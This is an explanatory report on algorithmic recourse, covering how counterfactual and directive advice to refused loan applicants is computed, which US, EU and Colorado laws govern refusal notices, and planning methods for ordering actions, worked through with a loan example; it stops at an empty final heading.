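# Algorithmic recourse as written advice: how it is phrased and whether people can act on it

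## What is algorithmic recourse, and what must a message about it say?

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision by changing things within their control. The term also covers methods for finding such changes. Most of the research concerns loans, and some concerns hiring, insurance, public services or bail. In each case, a model's output determines what happens to someone or helps an official decide.

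The models usually work on tabular data. Each applicant is a row in a table, and each column is a feature, such as income or the number of missed payments. The model takes a row as input and outputs either "approve" or "refuse".

A refused loan applicant will want to know why they were refused and what they can do about it. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) ask more precisely which profile would have led to the loan, and which actions would have led the applicant to that profile. Anyone who can run the model on made-up applicant data can answer the first question. The second is much harder and requires knowledge of the world outside the model. Karimi and colleagues hold that a person has recourse only if they have answers to both.

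The profile is a target set of feature values that would have produced the decision the person wanted. Researchers also call it the counterfactual. An action is something the person does, such as paying off a car loan, that changes one or more of those values. Recourse advice is the written message that tells the person what to change.

Algorithmic recourse takes the decision rule as given and shows a person what to change for a better result next time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, listed this as one of three things an explanation might do, along with helping someone understand the decision and giving them grounds to contest it. The definition has changed little since. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, describes recourse as identifying the changes that would let an individual overturn a decision.

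### A loan example

Take a lender that uses two features, yearly income in thousands of dollars and the debt ratio, which is yearly debt payments as a percentage of yearly income:

$$\text{score} = 0.04 \times \text{income} - 0.05 \times \text{debt ratio}$$

The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. One applicant earns $40,000 and pays $16,000 a year on her debts, so her debt-to-income ratio is 40%. Her score is 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4, so the lender refuses her.

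Two target states are easy to find. With an income of $50,000 and the ratio held at 40, the score is 2.0 − 2.0 = 0. With the income held at $40,000 and a ratio of 32, it is 1.6 − 1.6 = 0, which means debt payments of $12,800 a year, $3,200 less than she pays now. (A real raise would also lower the ratio, but this example treats the two as independent.) Any mixture of the two changes that gains 0.4 points would also work, so there are infinitely many target states, and a letter has room for only one or a few.

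### The nearest approved point

Wachter and colleagues choose the target state closest to where the applicant already is. For a given number $\lambda$, they look for the row $x'$ that minimises

$$d(x_i,x')+\lambda\,(f_w(x')-y')^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the applicant's row and $x'$ is a candidate target state. The model $f_w$ has fixed weights $w$ (0.04 and −0.05 in the example), and $y'$ is the wanted score, here 0. The first term, $d$, is the distance between $x_i$ and $x'$, and the second is a penalty for missing the wanted score. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the distance. In practice, the search finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the score is close enough to $y'$.

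For the distance they suggest

$$d(x_i,x')=\sum_{k\in F}\frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $F$ is the set of features, and $x_{i,k}$ and $x'_k$ are the two rows' values for feature $k$. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation: take the median of the feature across the data, note how far each person lies from it, and take the median of those gaps. Dividing by it puts dollars and percentage points on a common footing, and makes a move cheap where people vary a lot anyway.

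Suppose the median absolute deviation is $10,000 for income and 10 points for the debt ratio. The income target is then 10/10 = 1.0 away and the ratio target is 8/10 = 0.8 away, so the search moves toward a ratio of 32. The best candidate gets closer to 32 as $\lambda$ increases. At $\lambda = 10$ it is 34, which scores −0.1, and at $\lambda = 100$ it is 32.2, which scores −0.01. If the lender's letter gave 32.2 as the target, an applicant who reached exactly that ratio would be refused again, so someone has to round the figure down.

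The result depends on how distance is measured. If incomes varied twice as much, the income target would be only 0.5 away and the search would choose it. If the search used ordinary squared distance, counted in thousands of dollars and percentage points, it would choose neither target and would instead suggest an income of about $43,900 with a ratio of about 35.1. Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in data on law students. Squared distance spread small changes over every feature, while their own measure left the students' earlier grades alone and changed only a few values. They preferred this because a short list of changes is easier to communicate and understand.

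### The cheapest allowed change

That search can return a target state the person cannot reach. Wachter and colleagues give five law students as examples, and for two of them, both black, the computed changes include a different test score and being white. This is useless as advice, though it is valuable evidence of bias in the model and might support a complaint.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, build the restriction into the problem itself:

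$$\min\ \mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

The applicant's row is $x$, and $a$ is a list of changes to it, one number per feature, so $x+a$ is the target state. The condition $f(x+a)=+1$ requires the model to approve that state. $A(x)$ is the set of changes open to someone who starts from $x$. For an immutable feature such as age, the only entry in the set is zero. Others can move one way only: a person can gain a doctorate and cannot lose it. (Ustun and colleagues call $a$ itself an "action", but it only records that the ratio falls by 8 points. How the applicant brings that about is missing.)

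Cost replaces distance. One measure that they propose, meant for auditing a model, is the largest shift in percentile that any feature has to make:

$$\mathrm{cost}=\max_{j}\,|p'_j-p_j|$$

Here $j$ runs over the features that can change, $p_j$ is the percentile of the person's present value on feature $j$ (the share of the population at or below that value), and $p'_j$ is the percentile of the required value. Suppose a ratio of 40 is at the 70th percentile and a ratio of 32 at the 50th, while incomes of $40,000 and $50,000 are at the 45th and 70th. The cost is then 0.20 for the ratio target and 0.25 for the income target. Smaller changes to both would have a lower cost, since only the largest shift counts.

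The program can produce more than one answer. After each solution, it rules out that combination of features and solves again. Ustun and colleagues call the result a flipset, a table of current and required values with one entry per combination. In one of their flipsets, a person refused credit could raise the most recent payment from $0 to $790, or raise it to $515 and have two months with a zero balance in the past six instead of one.

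With this formulation, the solver can also prove that no allowed change would work. In a credit dataset of 30,000 people, Ustun and colleagues found that some versions of a model left part of the population with no recourse, and they traced the problem to one feature, whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. A nearest-point search gives no such proof. If it returns a change of race, there may or may not be another change that the person could make. A letter that suggests changes to someone who has no recourse would be false, however well it was worded.

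### What makes a target state good

Researchers judge target states mainly by four properties.

A target state is valid if reaching it produces the decision the person wants. For the applicant, a ratio of 32 is valid but 34 is not. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that this guarantee assumes the lender will still use the same model when the person reapplies. Even when the model stays the same, methods can fail to find a valid target state. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) tested 27 methods and measured validity as the share of refused cases for which a method finds a target state that the model approves. On credit data, their implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method scored 100% with a linear model and 70% with a small neural network.

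Sparsity is about how few features the advice changes, and proximity about how small the changes are in total. The two pull against each other. The applicant's mixed target state ($43,900 and 35.1) is closer than either of the others in plain straight-line distance, about 6.2 against 8 and 10, but it gives her two things to work on. Ahmed and colleagues found the same tension on a larger scale. On the credit data, which has 20 model inputs, these two methods were both fully valid with the linear model:

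| Method | Features changed, on average | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 7.7 | 0.128 |
| CoGS, a method from 2023 | 1.0 | 0.331 |

So a distance measure chosen for its sparsity does not guarantee a short list of changes. For someone writing a letter, one larger change seems much better than nearly eight small ones, which are hard to fit in a paragraph and harder to keep track of for six months. But Karimi and colleagues note that not all researchers accept that sparser is better.

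Actionability is the degree to which a particular person can carry out what the advice asks. Karimi and colleagues sort features into those a person can act on directly (a bank balance), those that change only as a result of something else (a credit score), and those that never change (a birthplace). Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, argue that this sorting, which is the same for everyone, is too coarse. They add hard limits for features that a particular person cannot change, and soft limits for features that she could change with more or less difficulty. Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu (2023), in *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse*, illustrate this with two people who have identical features but cannot act equally well on the same advice.

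In the loan example, one applicant with an income of $40,000 and a ratio of 40 might have a small car loan that she could pay off. Another with the same row might owe it all on a mortgage. Nothing computed from the row can distinguish them, so the lender has to ask what they owe or offer alternatives. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability (2026)* similarly argues that recommendations count as genuine options only if people can act on them and they differ enough in time and cost to suit different preferences.

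### The same result in three forms

Suppose $3,200 of the applicant's yearly payments goes to a car loan. The lender has chosen the ratio target and now has to write to her. It could use any of these wordings.

| Form | Message |
|---|---|
| Reason code | Debt payments too high in relation to income. |
| Counterfactual sentence | If your debt ratio had been 32% instead of 40%, with the same income, we would have approved your loan. |
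| Directive sentence | To get this loan, you need a debt ratio of 32% or less with your present income. If you pay off your car loan, your ratio will fall to 32%. |

A reason code is a short phrase naming a feature that weighed heavily in the decision. Legal notices of refusal often take this form. The applicant learns which feature counted against her but not how much it must change, so she might pay off $1,000 a year, apply again and still be refused. She also doesn't learn that a higher income would work as well. Ustun and colleagues stress this gap because the main reason for a refusal may not be the best feature to change.

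A counterfactual explanation gives values of certain features that would have changed the decision. In the original example from Wachter and colleagues, a person refused on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough, and so learns the size of the shortfall. The paper's general definition also requires everything else to stay the same, a condition that is easy to drop when shortening a letter. If the applicant moved to a lower-paid job and cut her debts enough to bring her ratio down to 32, the lender would refuse her again.

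A directive explanation gives both the target state and the actions that lead to it. The term comes from *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021), which distinguishes a specific version ("pay off your car loan") from a generic one ("reduce your total debt"). Of the three forms, only this one addresses the second question, what now. It is also the riskiest for the writer, because it contains claims about the applicant's life that the model never used: that she has a car loan, that clearing it removes $3,200 a year, and that she has the means to clear it.

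A message can work in four separate senses. The applicant may prefer it to another version. She may understand it well enough to say that the ratio has to reach 32% and that her income must not fall meanwhile. She may carry it out, which here means finding the money to clear the loan. And the changes she makes after reading it may win approval when she applies again. An applicant can understand the message but have no savings, or pay off the car in full and be refused again because the lender has since changed its model. Experiments seldom measure more than one or two of the four. Singh and colleagues, for example, measured only which explanation people preferred, and left open whether directive explanations help anyone decide what to do.

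## What are refused applicants told today?

A person refused a loan in the United States usually gets a short list of reason codes. People in the European Union can ask for a fuller explanation, and from January 2027 Colorado will require notices for refusals well beyond credit.

### Adverse action notices in US credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law from 1974, requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and Regulation B sets out the details. The lender must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must use the notice either to give the specific, principal reasons or to tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender cannot just write that she fell short of internal standards or missed the qualifying score.

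Regulation B comes with a sample form on which the lender ticks reasons from a list, such as "Length of employment" or "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". For the applicant with a debt ratio of 40%, the lender might tick "Excessive obligations in relation to income". The official commentary advises against giving more than four reasons. It also says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lawful notice can therefore omit both the direction and the size of the change needed for approval.

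The commentary lets lenders choose how to pick the principal reasons, and gives two example methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The choice can change which reason an applicant is given. Suppose that in the loan example those who just passed have an average income of $50,000 and an average ratio of 40. The applicant is 0.4 points behind them on income and level on debt, so her principal reason is income. If all applicants together average $45,000 and a ratio of 32, she is 0.2 points behind on income and 0.4 behind on debt, so her principal reason is debt. Neither method accounts for which of the two she could change more easily.

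Neither the Act nor Regulation B requires the lender to say how she could improve. If the lender used a credit report, another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles her to the credit score the lender used and the main factors that lowered it, but not to advice. The nearest thing to an exception is that a lender may respond to an incomplete application by writing to say what information is missing and when it is due, instead of refusing it.

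For a few years the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), pushed lenders to explain refusals more precisely. Its 2022 circular on complex algorithms held that a lender must give specific reasons even when its model is too opaque for the lender to explain. The next year, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking reasons on the sample form does not protect a lender if those reasons do not fit the case. In one of the circular's examples, reported in BH Law PLLC's *CFPB Circular 2023-03*, "insufficient projected income" is probably not specific enough if a model refuses someone because of their profession.

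Neither circular is in force. On 12 May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among them, and America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* lists the one on complex algorithms. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. According to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Act*, the Bureau did not dispute the documents' content. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific principal reasons, but they no longer have the regulator's account of how that duty applies to machine learning.

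### The European right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The right covers decisions that are made without real human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects. Unlike the American notice, this information is given only on request.

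Lawyers disputed for years how much this phrase required. The Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the applicant's right to an explanation.

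The court also suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, and the counterfactual sentence from the loan example seems to fit it well. But the court offered this as one acceptable way to explain a profile. It did not make it compulsory or require the differences in the data to be changes the person could achieve. An agency could apparently comply by telling a 25-year-old that the result would have been different at 40. That makes sense because the right is meant to let people check and contest a decision.

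Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and eligibility for public benefits. The person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, but it applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that the GDPR right does not. The article does not mention how to get a better result.

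It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act as adopted in 2024 set the date as 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act's implementation. The European Commission had proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter but covers only high-risk systems, so refused applicants may not be able to rely on it from the original date.

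### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. When an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must write to them within 30 days. It must describe the decision and the system's part in it in plain language, and tell them how to find out what data the system used. It must also explain their right to correct false data and their right to have a person reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable.

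The statute does not mention reasons. It leaves the details to the state's attorney general, whose office published draft rules in August 2026. The draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the organisation to give its principal reasons specifically. Naming "credit score and length of employment" would be enough, though this is no more informative than a reason code.

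The draft goes further in places. If a score was a principal reason, the organisation must disclose it, and if one fact led to automatic refusal, it must identify that fact. The sample wordings differ in whether they state the threshold. In one, an applicant learns that a credit score of 580 was an automatic denial factor, but not what score would have been enough. In another, someone refused help with the costs of buying a home learns that their income is above the programme's limit of $75,000.

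The draft comes closest to requiring advice when a job application is incomplete. An employer that rejects one would have to say what it still needs, for instance five years of employment history and all current professional licences, but it would not have to accept those documents unless the applicant asks for human review.

These duties start on 1 January 2027, so nobody can insist on them yet. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the law, but on 20 November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the January date. The department revised its draft on 6 October, and the wording may change again. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for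 at least twelve months to comply, complaining that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the deadline.

The reasons lenders give for refusing loans will change little. Under the August draft, a lender can send its usual federal notice if it adds the information Colorado requires about the system and the applicant's rights. California has rules that start on the same day, but they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that people there can ask how the system processed their information and what output it produced.

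### Reasons that lead nowhere

A notice can give specific, accurate reasons that still point the applicant to something that will not help. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, call these "reasons without recourse". They trace the problem to how lenders choose reasons for a complicated model's decisions, typically with SHAP or LIME. SHAP measures how much each of the applicant's values moves the model's output from its average, averaging over the orders in which the values could be added. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one for inputs close to the applicant's, and uses its weights as scores. The lender then lists the highest-scoring features.

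A toy example in the paper has 160 people and a model that approves only those who are under 60 and have at least $60,000 in savings. (No real lender could use this model, because US law does not let lenders count age against applicants aged 62 or over.) The model approves 40 of the 160, or 25%. For an applicant over 60 with less than $60,000, knowing either her age or her savings is enough to lower her chance of approval from 25% to zero, so SHAP splits the 25-point drop equally, with 12.5 points for each feature. A lender using these scores would list savings as a principal reason for refusing her, but the model would still refuse her because of her age, however much she saved.

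The responsiveness score measures what SHAP leaves out. For feature $j$ of a person with row $x$, it is

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\big(f(x+a)=+1 \mid a\in A_j(x)\big)$$

Here $A_j(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to that one feature, including any knock-on effects (a longer account history also makes a person older). The score is the share of those changes that lead to approval. In another toy example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none but not with one, so the score for loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because she cannot choose to change it. When a feature has too many possible values to list, the method samples them.

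A particular person may face further limits, and these can raise the score as well as lower it. If the 24-year-old can afford to pay off only one loan, for example, the one change open to her works, and her score rises from 2/3 to 1. The score is therefore not quite the upper bound on a feature's responsiveness that Cheon and colleagues describe. A score of zero is more dependable, because if no allowed change to a feature works, ruling some of them out cannot help.

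The paper tests the usual practice on three public lending datasets, listing up to four reasons for each refusal. These are the results for a logistic regression, a simple model of the kind many lenders use:

| Dataset | Refused people with no recourse | Refused people who could succeed by changing one feature | SHAP notices in which no listed feature works alone | The same, with unchangeable features removed |
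|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 22.2% | 41.0% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 74.2% | 100.0% | 65.1% |
| givemecredit | 15.6% | 72.4% | 46.8% | 33.1% |

Some of this failure is unavoidable. In the FICO data, only 41.0% of refused people have a single feature they could change to get approved, so at least 59% of notices must fail the test whichever reasons the lender picks. More of the failure was avoidable in the German data, where nearly three quarters of those refused had such a feature and SHAP listed it for none of them. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, helps less than one might expect.

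The test also changes only one feature at a time, so it counts a notice as useless even if changing two of the listed features together would succeed. In the FICO data, 36.8% of refused people needed such a combination. They could in principle find it by working on every listed feature, but ordinary notices don't suggest this.

Even a responsive feature can mislead when the lender names it without giving a number. In a version of givemecredit with unrounded values and a more complex model, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them at 66%, reject them at 55%, and approve them again below about 50%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. Cheon and colleagues checked how often changing a listed feature was enough by itself, kept working past some threshold, and had to be done in the direction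 people would expect. Fewer than 7% of notices listed even one feature that met all three conditions, and no notice listed only such features.

They propose listing only responsive features and sending no explanation to people whose result cannot change, while alerting the model's developers or a regulator. Replacing the American notice with this seems hard to reconcile with Regulation B, which requires a lender to disclose its principal reasons whether or not they are useful. Someone refused because of an unchangeable feature may also need to know it in order to complain of discrimination. It would be safer to keep the notice and use the score to check a second part of the letter, in which the lender says what the applicant could change.

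Except in the narrow case of missing information, none of the laws described here requires an organisation to name a target the person can reach or the actions that lead there. US credit law requires only reasons, and Colorado's draft rules would require much the same in other fields. The GDPR requires an explanation on request, which may take the form of a counterfactual, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation of the decision's main elements. A lender may still volunteer a target and actions, and Colorado's draft expressly allows organisations to add information that helps people understand how the system was used.

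## How does a target state become an ordered list of actions?

The refused applicant's target state is an income of $40,000 and a debt ratio of 32%. She can see how far she has to go, but not what she could do to get there, such as paying off her car loan. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) write in *Algorithmic Recourse* that counterfactual explanations inform people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there".

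To turn a target state into a list of actions, the lender needs to know which actions the applicant can take, how each would change her income and debts, and sometimes which should come first.

### When one change moves another

The searches described so far treat features as independent, so they can set income to $50,000 while the debt ratio stays at 40. Karimi and colleagues point out that making these changes in real life produces the target state only if the features a person changes affect no others, or if she keeps the others fixed, which may take extra effort.

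In their example, a home buyer earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and approves anyone whose total reaches $225,000, so this buyer is $25,000 short. An ordinary search returns a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if home buyers save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance. That counts for $15,000 in the lender's total, so the raise is enough to close the gap.

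Karimi and colleagues compute this with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. Here the balance is 30% of salary plus a personal remainder. The buyer's present figures fix that remainder at $2,500, because 30% of $75,000 is $22,500. The action then sets the salary to $85,000, and the equation gives the new balance, $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000. The search looks for the cheapest actions whose results the decision model approves:

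$$\min_{A}\ \mathrm{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x^{A})=+1$$

$A$ is a set of actions, and $x^{A}$ is the row that someone starting from $x$ ends up with after all the knock-on changes.

In the loan example, the link between the two features is plain arithmetic, since the debt ratio is yearly debt payments divided by income. If the applicant's payments stay at $16,000 and her income is $I$ thousand dollars, her ratio is $1600/I$. She needs

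$$0.04\,I-0.05\times\frac{1600}{I}\ \ge\ 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad I^2\ge 2000\quad\text{and}\quad I\ge 44.7214$$

An income of $44,722 is therefore enough. The earlier target of $50,000 asked for a raise more than twice as large as she needs.

She can also reduce her payments. If they come to $P$ thousand dollars a year, the condition becomes $I^2\ge 125P$. Paying off the car loan lowers $P$ from 16 to 12.8, so the condition is $I^2\ge 1600$, which her present income of $40,000 just meets.

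| What she does | Income | Yearly debt payments | Debt ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40,000 | $16,000 | 40.0% | −0.40 |
| Gets a raise to $44,722 | $44,722 | $16,000 | 35.8% | 0.00 |
| Gets a raise to $50,000 | $50,000 | $16,000 | 32.0% | 0.40 |
| Pays off the car loan | $40,000 | $12,800 | 32.0% | 0.00 |
| Gets a raise to $44,722 after borrowing for a course | $44,722 | $17,000 | 38.0% | −0.11 |

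In the last row, she takes a course to earn the raise and pays for it with a loan that costs $1,000 a year. The extra debt cancels part of the gain, so she would now need $46,098. Karimi and colleagues similarly note that finding a better-paid job changes both income and length of employment. If a lender's model gives higher scores for more years in the same job, a raise from a new employer may help less than the same raise from the present one, a difference that the advice "increase your income" leaves out.

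On German credit data, the causal search produced different advice from the ordinary search. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the ordinary search's advice was, in effect, to wait six years. The causal search's advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, and the repayment period would fall to 22 months as a result. This required 42% less effort by the paper's measure. Across 50 refused applicants, the ordinary actions required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones when the decision model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

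The direction of that result was guaranteed, because the causal search picks the action that takes the least effort under the same equations that predict the results. Its size depends on whether those equations are right. Karimi and colleagues chose the causal links and then estimated their strength by linear regression. In their later survey, they warn that observational data alone, meaning records of what happened without experiments, cannot identify a causal model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, though one method finds actions that work with high probability when only the direction of each influence is known.

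A lender can write that paying off the car loan will bring the applicant's debt-to-income ratio to 32%, provided her income and other debts stay the same, because the ratio is calculated from those figures. The lender can't be as sure in writing "Your savings will grow by $3,000", because that depends on her habits, and she may well spend the raise.

### Planning when an action may fail

The applicant can ask for a raise, but her employer decides whether she gets it. Singh and colleagues, who also asked people which wordings they preferred, set out a formal model that allows for this uncertainty. It comes from AI planning, in which a program receives a starting point, a goal and a list of possible actions, and works out how to reach the goal. The applicant's present profile is the starting point and her target state is the goal. The model can include several routes to the same goal, actions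 with uncertain results, and differences in how burdensome an action is for each person.

The standard mathematical model for such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probability of each possible next state and a reward or penalty for the move. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state, including those a person ends up in when something goes wrong.

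Suppose that paying off the car loan takes 5 units of effort and always works. Asking for a raise to $44,722 takes 1 unit and works 40% of the time, and she can ask only once. If she asks first and falls back on the car loan, her expected effort is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4, which is less than 5. The best policy can therefore be written as two sentences: "Ask your employer for a raise to $44,722. If you don't get it, pay off your car loan." If the chance of a raise were below 20%, going straight to the car loan would be better. These numbers are invented, and a lender would have trouble finding real ones.

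Singh and colleagues built a small working version with Q-learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and keeps a running estimate of how much reward each one leads to from each state. They ran it on some of their fifteen loan scenarios and used the actions it produced as a pattern for messages they wrote by hand.

*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) applies the same mathematics to past decisions, to find the few actions that, if taken differently, would have led to a better outcome. This suits a therapist reviewing a course of treatment more than an applicant deciding what to do next.

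More recently, *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) defines a counterfactual explanation as an alternative course of action, and suggests the cost of the actions as a natural measure of distance. The lender would then compare the raise with the car loan by what each requires of the applicant, rather than by how far the numbers move. The paper also notes that a planner which minimises only the set of facts a plan affects can leave irrelevant actions in it, so a letter based on that plan could give the applicant pointless tasks.

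*Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (Dasgupta, 2025) describes CoGS, a planner that uses logical rules and no probabilities. It is unrelated to the 2023 method of the same name in the earlier table. In one example, a bank refuses John because his credit score is below 600. He cannot raise the score directly, so the plan has him clear his debts first, which raises it to 620. The planner labels each change as direct or causal, so a writer can present the direct change as an instruction ("Clear your debts") and the causal one as a result for John to expect and check.

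A plan can be causally consistent and still be absurd as advice. In an example from census data, one of Dasgupta's paths to an income above $50,000 has an unmarried 28-year-old man become a husband, which then changes his marital status. The planner found paths like this in about one to three seconds, but the examples had only four to seven features, and Dasgupta lists slow computation as a limitation.

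With any of these planners, a person may still carry out a step imprecisely. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) studies this problem.

### Choosing the order

Order matters when an early step makes a later one easier. In *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation*, Naumann and Ntoutsi (2021) calculate the effort of each action by multiplying its basic effort by a discount factor between 0 and 1, which depends on the person's situation at that point. In their example, someone plans to get a degree, move to the United States and become a developer. The degree takes half the effort outside the US because tuition is cheaper. The job change takes half the effort for someone who already has the degree and lives in the US, and three quarters for someone who meets only one of those conditions. Studying, moving and then changing job takes 22.5 units of effort, compared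 with 27.5 for moving, changing job and then studying, although both orders lead to the same final profile.

Comparing the start and target states would miss this, along with any step the person later reverses. In another version of the example, a 19-year-old cuts their working hours to study and restores them when they change job. Their hours are the same at the start and the end, so a list of differences would leave them out, but without the cut the person might be unable to get the degree. The plan also shows that the person is 23 by the time they graduate, so the writer can include a timescale in the letter.

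Naumann and Ntoutsi search for plans with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters a pool of candidates and keeps the best. It scores plans by their total effort, the distance between start and target, and how often they change each feature. The last criterion leads it to return several plans that change different features, so a lender could offer the applicant a choice.

Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, choose the target state and the order together. Their method outputs a numbered list of feature changes. It needs a table $M$ showing how far one unit of change in each feature moves every other feature. The work left to do at step $k$ is

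$$\Delta^{(k)}=a_k-\sum_{l<k}M_{l,k}\,\Delta^{(l)}$$

where $a_k$ is the full change that the target requires in that step's feature, and the sum is what the earlier steps have already contributed. The solver minimises the usual distance cost plus a weighted total of the sizes of these $\Delta$ values.

In their made-up loan data, each extra point of job skill adds 6 to income. An ordinary search returned one change, which was to raise income by 5. The ordered method returned two, which were to raise job skill by 1 and then income by 6. The second step takes no work because the first already adds the 6 (6 − 6 × 1 = 0). A writer who copied the list would give the person two tasks, when the only task is to improve job skill and the higher income should follow.

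The order the method chooses can also mislead. In another example, health has to rise by 3, daily working hours by 1 and income by 4. Working the extra hour raises income by 4 but lowers health by 0.5, so a person who does that first then has to improve their health by 3.5. The method puts health first because the calculated improvement is then only 3, but this assumes that later steps leave the results of earlier ones unchanged. Someone who improved their health by 3 and then worked longer would presumably end up with a gain of only 2.5. Approval in this dataset depends on income and health, so they could follow every step and still be refused. A writer should recalculate the whole plan with all its side effects and check the final values before printing it.

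The table also relies on effects being linear. At an income of $40,000, another $1,000 lowers the loan applicant's ratio by about 1 point, but each further $1,000 lowers it by less. At an income of about $44,444, which would be enough if the rate stayed constant, her ratio would be 36% and her score −0.02, so the lender would refuse her again.

On four public datasets, the joint search always had a lower average cost than a simpler method that fixed the target first and then ordered the steps. The gain varied a lot. With one cost measure on home-equity credit data, the average fell from 3.35 to 1.57 for a neural network, but only from 3.26 to 3.22 for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

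In a small final step, Kanamori and colleagues drop the ordering between any two features that don't affect each other. This may be the most useful part for a letter, because people don't have to finish one change before starting an unrelated one. A list of three changes might then become "education before job skill, and working hours at any time".

### Following cases already in the data

Most of these methods need someone to supply or estimate the effect of one feature on another. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using a path through regions that contain many real cases, which it treats as a sign that a change is feasible.

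LocalFACE starts with the cases nearest to the person's own and moves towards those that the model scores more favourably, repeating this until it reaches a profile the model approves. It then joins real cases along the way into a network, keeping only links that pass through regions with many cases, and finds the shortest route through the network.

Small and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts whether a patient is ready to leave intensive care, where the order of actions can matter a great deal. For example, a patient may need to reach a higher oxygen level and come off supplementary oxygen, and doing one of these first may be simpler or more likely to succeed.

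The output is a series of intermediate profiles, which for the loan applicant might have debt ratios of 38, 35 and finally 32. These would make good milestones in a letter to someone who faces a long wait, but they aren't actions, and a single step can change several features at once. Loan data are also mostly snapshots of different people, so the presence of many applicants with a ratio of 35 doesn't show that any of them got there from 40.

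### A reason for each step

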